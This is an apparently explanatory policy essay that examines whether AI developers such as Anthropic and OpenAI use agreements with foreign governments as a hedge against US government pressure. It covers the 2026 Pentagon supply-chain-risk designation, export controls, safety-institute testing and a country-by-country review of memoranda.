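# Do AI developers use ties with foreign governments as a hedge against their own state?

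## What does it mean for an AI developer to hedge against its host state?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known examples, and all three are run from the United States. The US government therefore has far more power over them than any other government does. It buys their products, licenses their exports and can investigate them. They also work with other governments, for example by giving British officials early access to new models, signing memoranda with foreign ministries and planning data centres overseas. Much of this is ordinary business, but a company that depends heavily on one state also has a reason to build ties with others in case relations at home go bad. Anthropic's relations with the US government did go bad in early 2026, when the Pentagon moved to shut the company out of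 defence work after a quarrel over contract terms.

### The terms

A developer's *host state* is the state with legal power over its headquarters, most of its staff and its main computing. For most frontier developers that is the United States. Business scholars instead call this the "home country" and use "host country" for a foreign country where the company operates, as eCampusOntario's *Economic Integration, International Resource Movement, and Multinational Enterprises* explains. The same textbook treats political risk as harm from changes in a foreign host country's policy, which leaves out the risk an AI developer faces from its own state. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the World Bank Group's insurer against political risk, also counts disruption that starts in the home country, according to course material from the German university THWS.

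A *foreign tie* is any standing relationship between a developer and a foreign government. It may be a testing agreement, an infrastructure deal, an investment, a signed code of practice, or a memorandum of understanding (a written statement of planned cooperation, normally without legal force).

A *hedge* is a foreign tie that a developer keeps at least partly because it would reduce the harm if relations with the host state went bad. The word comes from finance, where a hedge is a holding that gains when another loses. The definition says "at least partly" because a company may want both customers in Japan and the Japanese government's support. It depends on the developer's purpose, so a tie kept for protection is a hedge even if it fails when the developer needs it, while a tie that nobody thought of as protection is not a hedge even if it ends up protecting the developer.

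The eCampusOntario textbook mentions a simple hedge against ordinary political risk, in which a multinational borrows in the country where it invests. If the government there later wrecks the investment, local lenders share the loss. An AI developer worried about its host state needs a less direct hedge, one that works through a foreign government with no authority over the developer's headquarters. A developer that hedges stays in its host state, unlike one that chooses *exit*, which means moving the headquarters, staff, computing, stock listing or legal seat out of that state, or credibly threatening to.

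### What a host state can do to a developer

The most obvious way for a state to put pressure on an AI developer is through procurement. A US agency can end most contracts for its own convenience, paying for work done but not for the profit the contractor expected to make later. It can also change the terms on which it will buy. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* describes a January 2026 Pentagon memorandum that required officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts within 180 days. A developer that wants to forbid some lawful uses of its model must then accept the clause or lose the Pentagon as a customer.

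A *supply-chain-risk designation* goes further. It is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from some or all defence work. Two statutes provide for it. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from certain military purchases. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can apply to all federal contracts. According to a guide for contractors on Mondaq, a council of agencies must approve the designation, the company has 30 days to respond, and the federal appeals court in Washington can review the result. A separate section of the act lets an agency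 head act on that agency's own purchases.

The Pentagon invoked both statutes against Anthropic and applied the designation to all of the company's affiliates, products and services, according to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm. Because the two legal bases are separate, a company can win against one and remain under the other. Government lawyers made this argument to the appeals court in September, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how far this power extends. Rosen points out that Congress wrote section 3252 for foreign threats, and that the Pentagon had previously applied it to vendors such as China's Huawei. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare found serious flaws in the designation but accepted that a military that relies on a model has reason to worry about a vendor that might withhold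 it.

Export controls matter most for hedging because they still apply when a developer operates abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department lists technologies that nobody may send to certain countries without a licence. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first issuing a public rule. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which complicates work at laboratories with many foreign researchers. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, but the rule showed that officials could treat the model itself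 as an export, as they already did chips.

The host state controls computing largely through the same licences. A developer that wants to run its models in a Gulf data centre needs Commerce Department approval for the advanced American chips inside, so the deal can look like independence from Washington while still requiring its consent. The host state's *reach* is the share of a developer's foreign business that it can itself cut off, and a data centre full of licensed chips lies well within it. Federal officials have a weaker hold on computing at home, through permits, public land and rules on grid connections.

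Three other levers need less explanation:

- Compulsory production orders. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers'. The administration threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026 and then apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation, Lawfare reported. Whether the act could force a company to change how its model behaves is unsettled.
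- Investigations. The Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and congressional committees can demand documents and testimony. A company can fight such a demand in court, but even an inquiry that ends in nothing costs money and executives' time.
- Visas. The Immigration and Nationality Act lets the president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose arrival he finds harmful to the country. In September 2025 President Trump used that power to attach a $100,000 payment to new petitions for the H-1B, a skilled-worker visa common among engineers.

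A foreign tie could reduce the harm from some of these measures more easily than from others. Foreign customers can replace part of the revenue from a lost contract, and an office in London or Toronto can employ a researcher who cannot get a US visa. A foreign government could probably do little directly about a subpoena.

### Safety institutes, and what they can require

Many of these ties run through *safety institutes*, government bodies that test advanced AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, is among the strongest. It reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Its most valued work is *pre-release testing*, in which a developer lets the institute examine a model before its public release. AISI staff look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, and the developer can then fix what they find.

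AISI cannot insist on any of this and depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment among ten gaps in British law. The committee also noted that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models, a difficulty that new legislation would only partly solve. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, but it could not easily compel a company willing to do without British customers.

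The UK's voluntary system for testing AI models may not last. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator able to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still defending the voluntary system but did not rule out a law. By October Narayan (2026) was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

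The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its main agreements with developers carry the older name. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models and often with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners that month, and that officials had renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year,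 about an eighth of AISI's, and reports that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI cannot legally compel testing either. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but it leaves agencies' existing powers intact. A developer that turns CAISI away is therefore refusing a government that can cancel its contracts, hold up its export licences and open an investigation. CAISI also seems to be moving closer to the rest of that government. In October,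 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Testing by AISI is also voluntary in law, but a developer is much freer to refuse it, because it risks only the loss of British goodwill and perhaps a future British law.

Some foreign authorities can compel AI developers to cooperate. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they have their headquarters, and lets the European Commission demand documents and access to a model. Developers' mostly voluntary dealings with foreign testing institutes are therefore not typical of their dealings with foreign governments in general.

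### Other reasons for the same behaviour

A developer that opens an office in a foreign capital, signs a memorandum with that country's government and promises to build there may be seeking protection against the US government, but there are at least four more ordinary possible reasons.

A company may sign a memorandum with a foreign government simply to increase sales, since governments are large customers and influence other buyers. Of the rival explanations, this is the hardest to separate from hedging, because foreign revenue makes a developer less dependent on US contracts whether or not anybody planned it that way. The company may instead be obeying foreign law. A company official who deals with regulators in Brussels because the AI Act requires it is doing compliance work, even if the relationship later proves useful.

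The wish for better safety testing is an especially important possible motive in the British case. AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release work with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. A developer that cared only about finding flaws would have good reason to send its models to AISI, even if it had no quarrel with the US government. The Washington Times (2026) reported that when the White House was drafting Executive Order 14409 with a 90-day period of government access, companies worried that the wait could stop them from sharing models with allied countries' testers. This suggests that the companies valued foreign testing, but it doesn't show whether they valued it for the testing itself or for the relationship with those governments.

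Finally, the developer may be carrying out the host state's own policy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme promoting exports of American AI in complete packages, from chips to applications, so that other countries would build on US technology rather than its rivals'. A data-centre deal made under such a policy binds the developer more closely to the US government, but from the outside it may look much like a hedge against it.

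### Four signs of a hedge

Companies rarely explain their motives in public, so outsiders have to infer them from behaviour. Four observable facts would make hedging a more likely explanation. Each is stronger evidence against some rival explanations than against others.

*The tie grows after a clash with the host state.* If a developer loses a Pentagon contract in March and announces a large foreign expansion in April, the timing suggests hedging. It is especially strong evidence against compliance as the motive, since legal deadlines don't depend on such disputes. But big deals take months to negotiate, so the April announcement may result from talks that began the previous autumn. The foreign government may also have approached the company because of the dispute. And a company that has just lost a customer looks for others, which is selling rather than hedging.

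*The tie costs more than its commercial return.* A developer that spends more on a relationship than it earns from it presumably gets some other benefit. This is hard to measure, because frontier developers spend heavily on markets that may become profitable only years later, and outsiders seldom see the terms. The benefit might also be safety rather than a hedge, as with pre-release testing, which takes up engineers' time and earns nothing directly.

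*The tie gives the foreign government something to lose.* A government would have reason to object to Washington damaging the company if it could lose local jobs, public services built on the developer's model, or access to unreleased systems as a result. But almost any large investment has this effect, whatever the motive.

*The host state did not ask for it.* If a tie was unrequested, the export-policy explanation is weaker, because the tie cannot be mere obedience. But officials make many requests in private, so a lack of public evidence proves little. Most ordinary foreign sales are unrequested too. A requested tie can also be a hedge, since a developer might accept a deal that Washington wanted and also value the protection it offers.

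Several signs together can still be weak evidence of hedging, because a single rival explanation can account for them all. A developer might, for example, give AISI early access to a model without any prompting from Washington. The arrangement takes staff time and brings in no revenue, and it gives Britain something to lose because AISI's way of working depends on such access. Three of the four signs are present, but a sincere interest in safety testing would explain all three. The signs are stronger evidence of hedging when a developer makes a large investment that makes little commercial sense soon after a clash with Washington. Even then, a board paper or an email giving protection from Washington as a reason would be much stronger evidence, but a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against writing one.

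## What ties have developers built with foreign governments, and do they look like a hedge?

Between February 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft made at least eleven arrangements with foreign governments. Most are memoranda of a page or two. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the British government's memorandum is with Google LLC of Mountain View, California, which is subject to US law.

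| Date | Developer and government | Main terms | Binding? | Known US position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic, UK | AI in public services; continued research with AISI | No | None |
| May 2025 | OpenAI, any interested country ("OpenAI for Countries") | Local data centres; customised ChatGPT; partners invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project | Depends on the deal | Coordinated, according to OpenAI |
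| July 2025 | OpenAI, UK | AI in public services; possible data centres; more exchange with AISI | No | None |
| July 2025 | Anthropic and others, EU code of practice | Commitments on safety, transparency and copyright | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | Opposed the draft |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic, Japan | Cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute | Probably not | None |
| Dec 2025 | Google DeepMind, UK | Priority access to models for AISI, for 36 months | No | Encouraged UK technology ties in general |
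| Apr 2026 | Anthropic, Australia | Safety exchanges; usage data; rules for any data centres | No | None |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, Singapore | Applied AI laboratory; more than S$300 million | Probably not | None |
| June 2026 | Microsoft, Singapore | Ways to test frontier models | Probably not | None |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, South Korea | Safety tests in Korean; information on cyber threats | Probably not | None |
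| Oct 2026 | Anthropic, Singapore | Exchanges on model evaluation and incident response | Probably not | None |

### What the published texts contain

Anthropic's British memorandum came first, and the later ones resemble it. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) sets out plans by the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explore AI tools that would help citizens use government services online, continue research Anthropic was already doing with AISI, and look into securing the supply chain for advanced AI. Anthropic also offered data from its Economic Index, a running study of how people use its model, Claude. The memorandum is not legally binding, but it did lead to work. The government later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its main website, GOV.UK, starting with help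 for jobseekers, and Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum.

OpenAI signed a similar document five months later. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has more on infrastructure, including possible participation in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has marked out for data centres. It also has a section on sharing technical information with AISI. Much of the memorandum lists things the parties "may" do.

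Google DeepMind's commitments are firmer. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will give AISI priority technical access to its frontier models and British scientists priority access to its research tools. It also declares support for the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on joint work in strategic technologies. Google could therefore defend the arrangement in Washington as the kind of cooperation its own government had asked for.

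The fourth full text is the memorandum with Anthropic that the Australian Government (2026) published on 1 April. Anthropic agreed to hold technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute, to use its own Economic Index to study mining, farming, healthcare and finance there, and to follow the government's expectations for data centres. The two sides also planned to forecast how much computing the region would need. The memorandum has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no preference in procurement.

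A developer that wanted protection from its own government would presumably ask for more. It might want a minimum volume of purchases, a promise of diplomatic support, or a guaranteed place to run its models if the US government acted against it at home. None of the four texts contains anything like this. But that is only weak evidence against hedging, because no close ally of the United States would publish a promise to defend an American company against the American government, and a tie can create goodwill that neither side writes down.

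The EU code of practice is a voluntary document that helps companies show they are complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Anthropic agreed to it in July 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*), and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also signed. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had written to the European Commission to object to the draft. Four American developers therefore signed a code that their host state opposed, which is an unusually clear example of the fourth sign of a hedge. But the law explains their decision better than hedging does, since the AI Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025.

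Anthropic's later dealings with Brussels don't look like an attempt to win a protector there. Constantin reports that the EU's AI Office has struggled to get the documents and model access it can legally demand, including for Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic may not have been entirely free to share more, since the US government was also asking for new models to be held back from British testers. Even so, Anthropic's relationship with the EU, the largest foreign power an American developer could hope to befriend, looks like a strained one between a regulator and a company it regulates.

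### Anthropic before and after February 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis in February 2026, and by 6 March the government was going ahead with designating the company a supply-chain risk. In the year or so before, Anthropic had signed memoranda with Britain and Japan and joined the EU code. In the eight months after, it signed with Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The pace increased modestly, but the company was also growing very fast. According to Anthropic, its annualised revenue rose from $87 million at the start of 2024 to more than $5 billion in August 2025.

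In the same 2025 announcement, Anthropic said that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, and it named South Korea, Australia and Singapore as examples of countries where use per person was higher than in America. Those are the three countries it signed agreements with after the clash. Anthropic had identified them as strong markets months before it had any reason to seek protection from the Pentagon.

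**Australia.** The Australian memorandum is the easiest to check because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released some of its papers under freedom of information law. An assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, met Anthropic in the United States on 11 August 2025. On 18 February 2026 he met Amodei at a summit in India to discuss the company's investment plans and "progress discussions on the MoU". Talks were therefore under way before the designation, although the quarrel with the Pentagon had already begun. The designation might still have hurried the signing, which came five weeks later.

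According to the ministers' briefing for the signing on 1 April, Australia wanted investment, and Anthropic wanted to discuss Amodei's views on AI and opportunities to invest. Officials attributed the company's interest in Australian data centres to the prospect of cheap renewable energy. They suggested that ministers advertise Australia as "a stable and secure operating context". Almost any investment agency would say this, though it may have appealed to a company in Anthropic's position. According to the briefing, the United States was still the only country where Anthropic was building its own data centres. Elsewhere it bought space in other companies' buildings.

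The department blacked out two passages that could help explain Anthropic's motives. One is the second item on the list of what Anthropic wanted. The other is the section headed "Sensitivities", which officials withheld under an exemption for material that could damage Australia's international relations. The withheld text might be about the Pentagon dispute, but it might equally be about China or some other policy disagreement.

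Neither Anthropic nor the Australian government committed much to their arrangement. Anthropic (2026) announced A$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions, far less than the $150 million it later pledged to a US federal science programme. It also promised to share safety findings and take part in joint evaluations, but GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) notes that the arrangement mirrors ones the company already had with institutes in Britain, Japan and the United States. Since Anthropic has a similar arrangement with a US institute, the Australian one is unlikely to be a hedge against the US government.

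The timing is more striking in South Korea. In June 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic from selling its two most capable models to foreigners. Within days, on 17 June, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul (Anthropic, 2026). A day later it added details of a memorandum with the Ministry of Science and ICT, under which the Korea AI Safety Institute will help evaluate Claude in Korean and the two sides will exchange information about cyber threats. Anthropic announced deals with Samsung SDS, LG CNS and the internet company NAVER at the same event. An office, a ministry's signature and contracts with several of a country's largest companies take longer than a few days to arrange, so the ban cannot have caused the plan. It may have made both sides keener to go ahead in public, but there is no evidence of that.

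**Singapore.** Anthropic's memorandum with Singapore is dated 14 October, long enough after the clash that the whole negotiation could have been a response to it. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed it with the top official of the digital ministry. It covers exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. Anthropic opened its Singapore office the same day. Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*, found twelve local vacancies on the company's website, in fields typical of a sales office, such as sales, marketing, recruitment and finance. Anthropic also came to Singapore late. Asia Tech Review's *Anthropic is missing out on Asia* had criticised it for having no office there and for missing the government's big AI push, which had attracted OpenAI, Google and Nvidia.

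Singapore has a great deal to lose if the US government damages Anthropic, though mainly as an investor. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in the company in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026, Koh reports. The asset manager Macquarie has announced that GIC is also a partner in building data centres for Anthropic. This is the best example of the third sign in Anthropic's record. But GIC became a shareholder months before the dispute, and a company building frontier models needs enormous sums from whoever will provide them. The memorandum gives Singapore much less to lose. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, told reporters that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models.

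Foreign governments had their own reasons to want these agreements. European and Canadian leaders were already trying to rely less on American technology firms, and the June ban increased their fear of an American "kill switch" for AI, as PYMNTS reported. A government with that fear might build up a domestic rival, but it might also want closer contact with the American developer whose models its offices and companies already depend on. Some of the increase after February 2026 may therefore reflect Anthropic's customers hedging against the American government.

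### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI has the most ambitious programme of foreign ties, which it has presented from the start as an extension of American policy. On 7 May 2025 it offered interested governments help with building data centres, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and public services, and a joint fund for local start-ups (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI had announced with President Trump that January. OpenAI aimed for ten national or regional projects in the first phase, all "in coordination with the US government".

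In its statement of security principles for the programme, OpenAI lists among its guiding aims promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI" through an international coalition and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. It also describes approaching US export-control officials on its own initiative. Three months after the launch, OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* called the programme a way of building AI worldwide on "US-led rails".

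Companies write such documents partly for officials in Washington, and OpenAI needed export licences, so its language alone doesn't establish its motive. A better test is what would happen if OpenAI fell out with the US government. Its foreign data centres would still depend on those licences. The local government could not easily keep the service running by itself, because nobody can access OpenAI's models without its approval. Much of the partner's money might already be in the United States, under US jurisdiction. Foreign governments with investments at stake might complain to Washington, which would be some help. Apart from that, the programme adds to the business that the US government could cut off.

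OpenAI launched its programme two months before Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of American AI, so the company was not simply obeying the government. It was selling something that the administration was about to endorse. Sales and host-state policy together explain nearly everything in the programme.

OpenAI's agreement with Singapore is a useful comparison for Anthropic's. In May, OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to the country, according to *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Constantin puts that at about US$235 million and adds that the new laboratory, OpenAI's first applied AI lab outside the United States, would have roughly 200 jobs. Anthropic's arrangement, signed five months later, came with neither a sum nor a headcount. The developer that the Pentagon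 had blacklisted thus made a smaller commitment than the one on good terms with the administration, the opposite of what one would expect if hedging were the main reason for such deals. The comparison is imperfect because US officials also intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer, though only after OpenAI had signed.

### The "countries plan"

The one documented case of people at a developer discussing how to play governments off against each other dates from 2017. According to The New Yorker, OpenAI's leaders considered that year how the company could enrich itself by setting world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war for its technology. Staff called it the "countries plan". PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* relays The New Yorker's account, which draws on interviews and documents from the time. Jack Clark, then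 OpenAI's policy director and later Anthropic's head of policy, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would have to give OpenAI money because refusing would feel dangerous. OpenAI says that nobody took such a plan seriously and that staff only discussed, at a high level, how to encourage cooperation between nations.

An earlier version of the story had much weaker support. Al-Sibai's *Puppet Masters* recounts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said on a podcast that he had heard "from multiple people" of a plan to auction advanced AI to the American, Chinese and Russian governments. The magazine's documents make it reasonable to believe that the discussion took place, though how far it went is still disputed.

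Even on the least flattering account, the purpose was to raise money for a young research organisation, not to hedge against the US government, and nobody is reported to have worried about what that government might do to it. The episode does show that executives understood early on that rivalry between governments could give a developer bargaining power, but it is poor evidence about agreements with the Australian or South Korean governments nine years later.

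### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's memorandum with Singapore, signed on 12 June 2026, grew out of Singapore's anxiety about an American AI model. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) connects it to worldwide concern about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown software flaws and exploit them without help. Singapore wanted ways to access frontier models for testing and Microsoft could help, which explains the agreement without assuming that Microsoft was hedging against the US government.

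A promise that Microsoft made in Europe comes closer to a hedge. In April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise covered every government, but the United States was the only one that both could give such an order and worried Europeans at the time. Microsoft was siding in advance with its foreign customers against a possible act of its own government, apparently to keep them from leaving. The promise protects Microsoft's European sales, but it would do little for the company in a dispute with the US government.

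Meta has done roughly the opposite of hedging. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would work with President Trump to push back against foreign governments that he said were going after American companies. He was talking mainly about rules on online speech, but Meta took a similar position on AI. In July 2025 its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign the EU code of practice, which he thought created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

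Meta, then, looked to Washington for protection against Brussels. That makes sense, because its very large European business is heavily regulated and it has no comparable fight with the Pentagon. But it also makes Meta more dependent on the US government, since a company that needs the president's help against Europe can hardly oppose him at home. Anthropic and Meta face the same governments but have had their worst trouble with different ones. A developer's foreign policy seems to depend at least as much on which government is causing it trouble as on any general wish to spread its risks.

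### What Anthropic has said about its motives

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Delaware company with its principal office in San Francisco, so the flotation leaves it based in the United States. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors the Pentagon was among its risks. An earlier draft of the prospectus warned that the US government's actions and attitudes towards Anthropic could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

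This is good evidence that Anthropic had a reason to hedge, but not that it did. Securities law requires a company to tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic's lawyers would have listed this one whether or not anyone had thought of Singapore as a hedge against it. Foreign sales are also an imperfect hedge, because the US government can block them, as it did in June when it banned Anthropic from selling its best models abroad without changing any foreign agreement.

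Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, also finds warnings in the filing that the US government could restrict AI companies from serving customers linked to China, and that Beijing could shut out American models in return. Foreign ties would make this danger worse. Anthropic had already given up much of that business voluntarily. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) said that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first" and pointed out that Anthropic alone among frontier developers refused service to firms anywhere in the world with majority Chinese ownership. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Google, by contrast, sold advanced AI to Singapore-registered arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. So Anthropic, which had the most reason to seek support abroad, was also the strictest about which foreigners it would serve. That would be a strange policy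 for a company trying to reduce its dependence on the US in general, but it is compatible with a narrower hedge that relies only on US allies.

On 4 August 2026 Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy, "strategic international engagement" and relations with governments worldwide. Cuéllar is a former California Supreme Court justice who had just left the presidency of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reports that he would work from San Francisco, manage relations with both the US government and foreign ones, and try to find common ground with the Trump administration. A spokesperson called him a consensus builder. The company's account to Reuters suggests that it was not preparing a foreign policy independent of Washington, though appointing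 a diplomat-like figure five months after the designation could look like that.

The appointment is thus better evidence of an effort to repair relations at home than to replace them. A company can do both, and putting one executive in charge of domestic and foreign relations would make it easier to use its relationship with one government in dealing with another. Before the appointment, in September 2025, Anthropic had also said it would double its Washington staff and open a permanent office there the following year, according to an Axios article that the Australian officials kept in their file.

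Executives have given commercial and safety reasons for the individual agreements. In Singapore, Mann said that nobody knows what a new model can do until people test it, and that safety institutes help to find out. His colleague Dale Finlay, who runs the South-East Asian business, talked about local talent and demanding customers. Anthropic opened its first Asia-Pacific office in Tokyo in 2025 and signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute. While there, Amodei called Japan "a vital hub for growing our business", according to Anthropic. Speakers at office openings can be expected to say such things, so their remarks don't rule out a further motive.

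### The appeal to the United Nations

On 23 September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to the UN Security Council to ask for international rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports that leading developers urged the council to set common safety standards and warned that AI systems could escape human control, help people develop biological weapons and concentrate power in too few hands. President Trump, in New York that week to address the General Assembly, called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). At the summit in New Delhi that February, his technology adviser Michael Kratsios had already said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", in remarks that Common Dreams published.

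Both men were therefore asking other governments for something they knew their host state opposed, which was a bold request, particularly for Amodei. International standards might also protect a developer, since a company whose model had passed an agreed test would be in a stronger position if the US government then blocked it on safety grounds.

But their proposals earlier in the year left the US government in charge. At the G7 summit in June, just after the export ban, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted its members to share structured access to frontier models and trade chips with each other while excluding China. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that Altman proposed a standards forum that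 the United States might lead. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, as agreeing that the US should set the terms for a body with international reach.

At the G7, Amodei told the leaders to put international cooperation ahead of unilateral action, DW reported. This sounds more like a complaint about Washington, which had acted unilaterally against his company only days earlier, and he may well have had the ban in mind. Still, a developer that wanted other countries to restrain the US government would be unwise to propose giving that government the leading role. The three companies seem to have wanted one predictable set of rules, under American leadership if possible, and to have kept asking for it after the White House refused. Altman, who was also there, had much less to fear from the administration than Amodei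 did and asked for much the same thing, so Anthropic's need for protection can't be the main reason for the appeal.

### How much hedging explains

Applied to each arrangement, the four signs give a fairly thin result:

| Tie | Grew after a clash? | Costs more than it earns? | Gives the foreign government something to lose? | Not requested by the US? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, UK | No | Slightly, in staff time for testing | Yes: AISI's access and the GOV.UK assistant | Apparently |
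| Anthropic, EU code | No | Only as the price of selling in Europe | Little | Yes, the US objected |
| Anthropic, Japan | No | No sign of it | Little | Apparently |
| Anthropic, Australia | Signed after, but talks began earlier | No, the sums are small | Little so far | Apparently |
| Anthropic, South Korea | Yes, by days | No sign of it | Little | Apparently |
| Anthropic, Singapore | Yes | No sign of it | Yes, through GIC's investment | Apparently |
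| OpenAI for Countries | No | Unclear | Yes, where projects go ahead | No, OpenAI coordinated with it |
| OpenAI, UK | No | No sign of it | Some, through work with AISI | Apparently |
| OpenAI, Singapore | No | Unclear | Yes: a laboratory and about 200 jobs | Apparently |
| Google DeepMind, UK | No | Slightly, in staff time | Yes: priority access | Partly, it fits a US-UK deal |
| Microsoft, Singapore | No | No sign of it | Little | Apparently |

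Anthropic's tie with Singapore comes closest to the profile of a hedge, with three of the four signs. The missing sign is cost, which matters because a company buying protection would probably pay something for it, and a sales office in one of its best markets should pay for itself. The "apparently" entries in the last column deserve little weight, since the Trump administration wanted American AI to spread abroad in general and had no need to request each deal. In March, critics of the Pentagon's designation argued that punishing Anthropic undermined the White House's own aim of exporting American technology, according to *US designation against Anthropic could undermine global strategy* (Whitford, 2026). On that view, Anthropic's foreign expansion was serving US policy.

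Sales explain the largest part of the pattern, especially in Asia, where Anthropic went to countries that already used Claude heavily and OpenAI, under less pressure, spent more. Legal compliance explains adherence to the EU code. Work with AISI is mostly about testing and began before the quarrel. OpenAI for Countries combines sales with the host state's own policy, as does Google DeepMind's British agreement to some extent.

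Hedging is a plausible additional motive for Anthropic from the spring of 2026. The company had told investors that its own government could hurt it, and it kept signing agreements abroad. Someone at Anthropic had probably noticed that a friendly government in Canberra or Singapore might one day be useful. But the known negotiations either began before the worst of the dispute or have a good commercial explanation, and no published document connects them to the dispute. The early dates don't entirely rule out hedging, since a careful company would make friends before it needed them, but they make it hard to argue that the dispute created the ties.

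Some of these governments now have money or public services that depend on Anthropic, whether or not the company meant these ties as a hedge. GIC, for example, has billions at risk.

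## How could a foreign government protect a developer from its host state?

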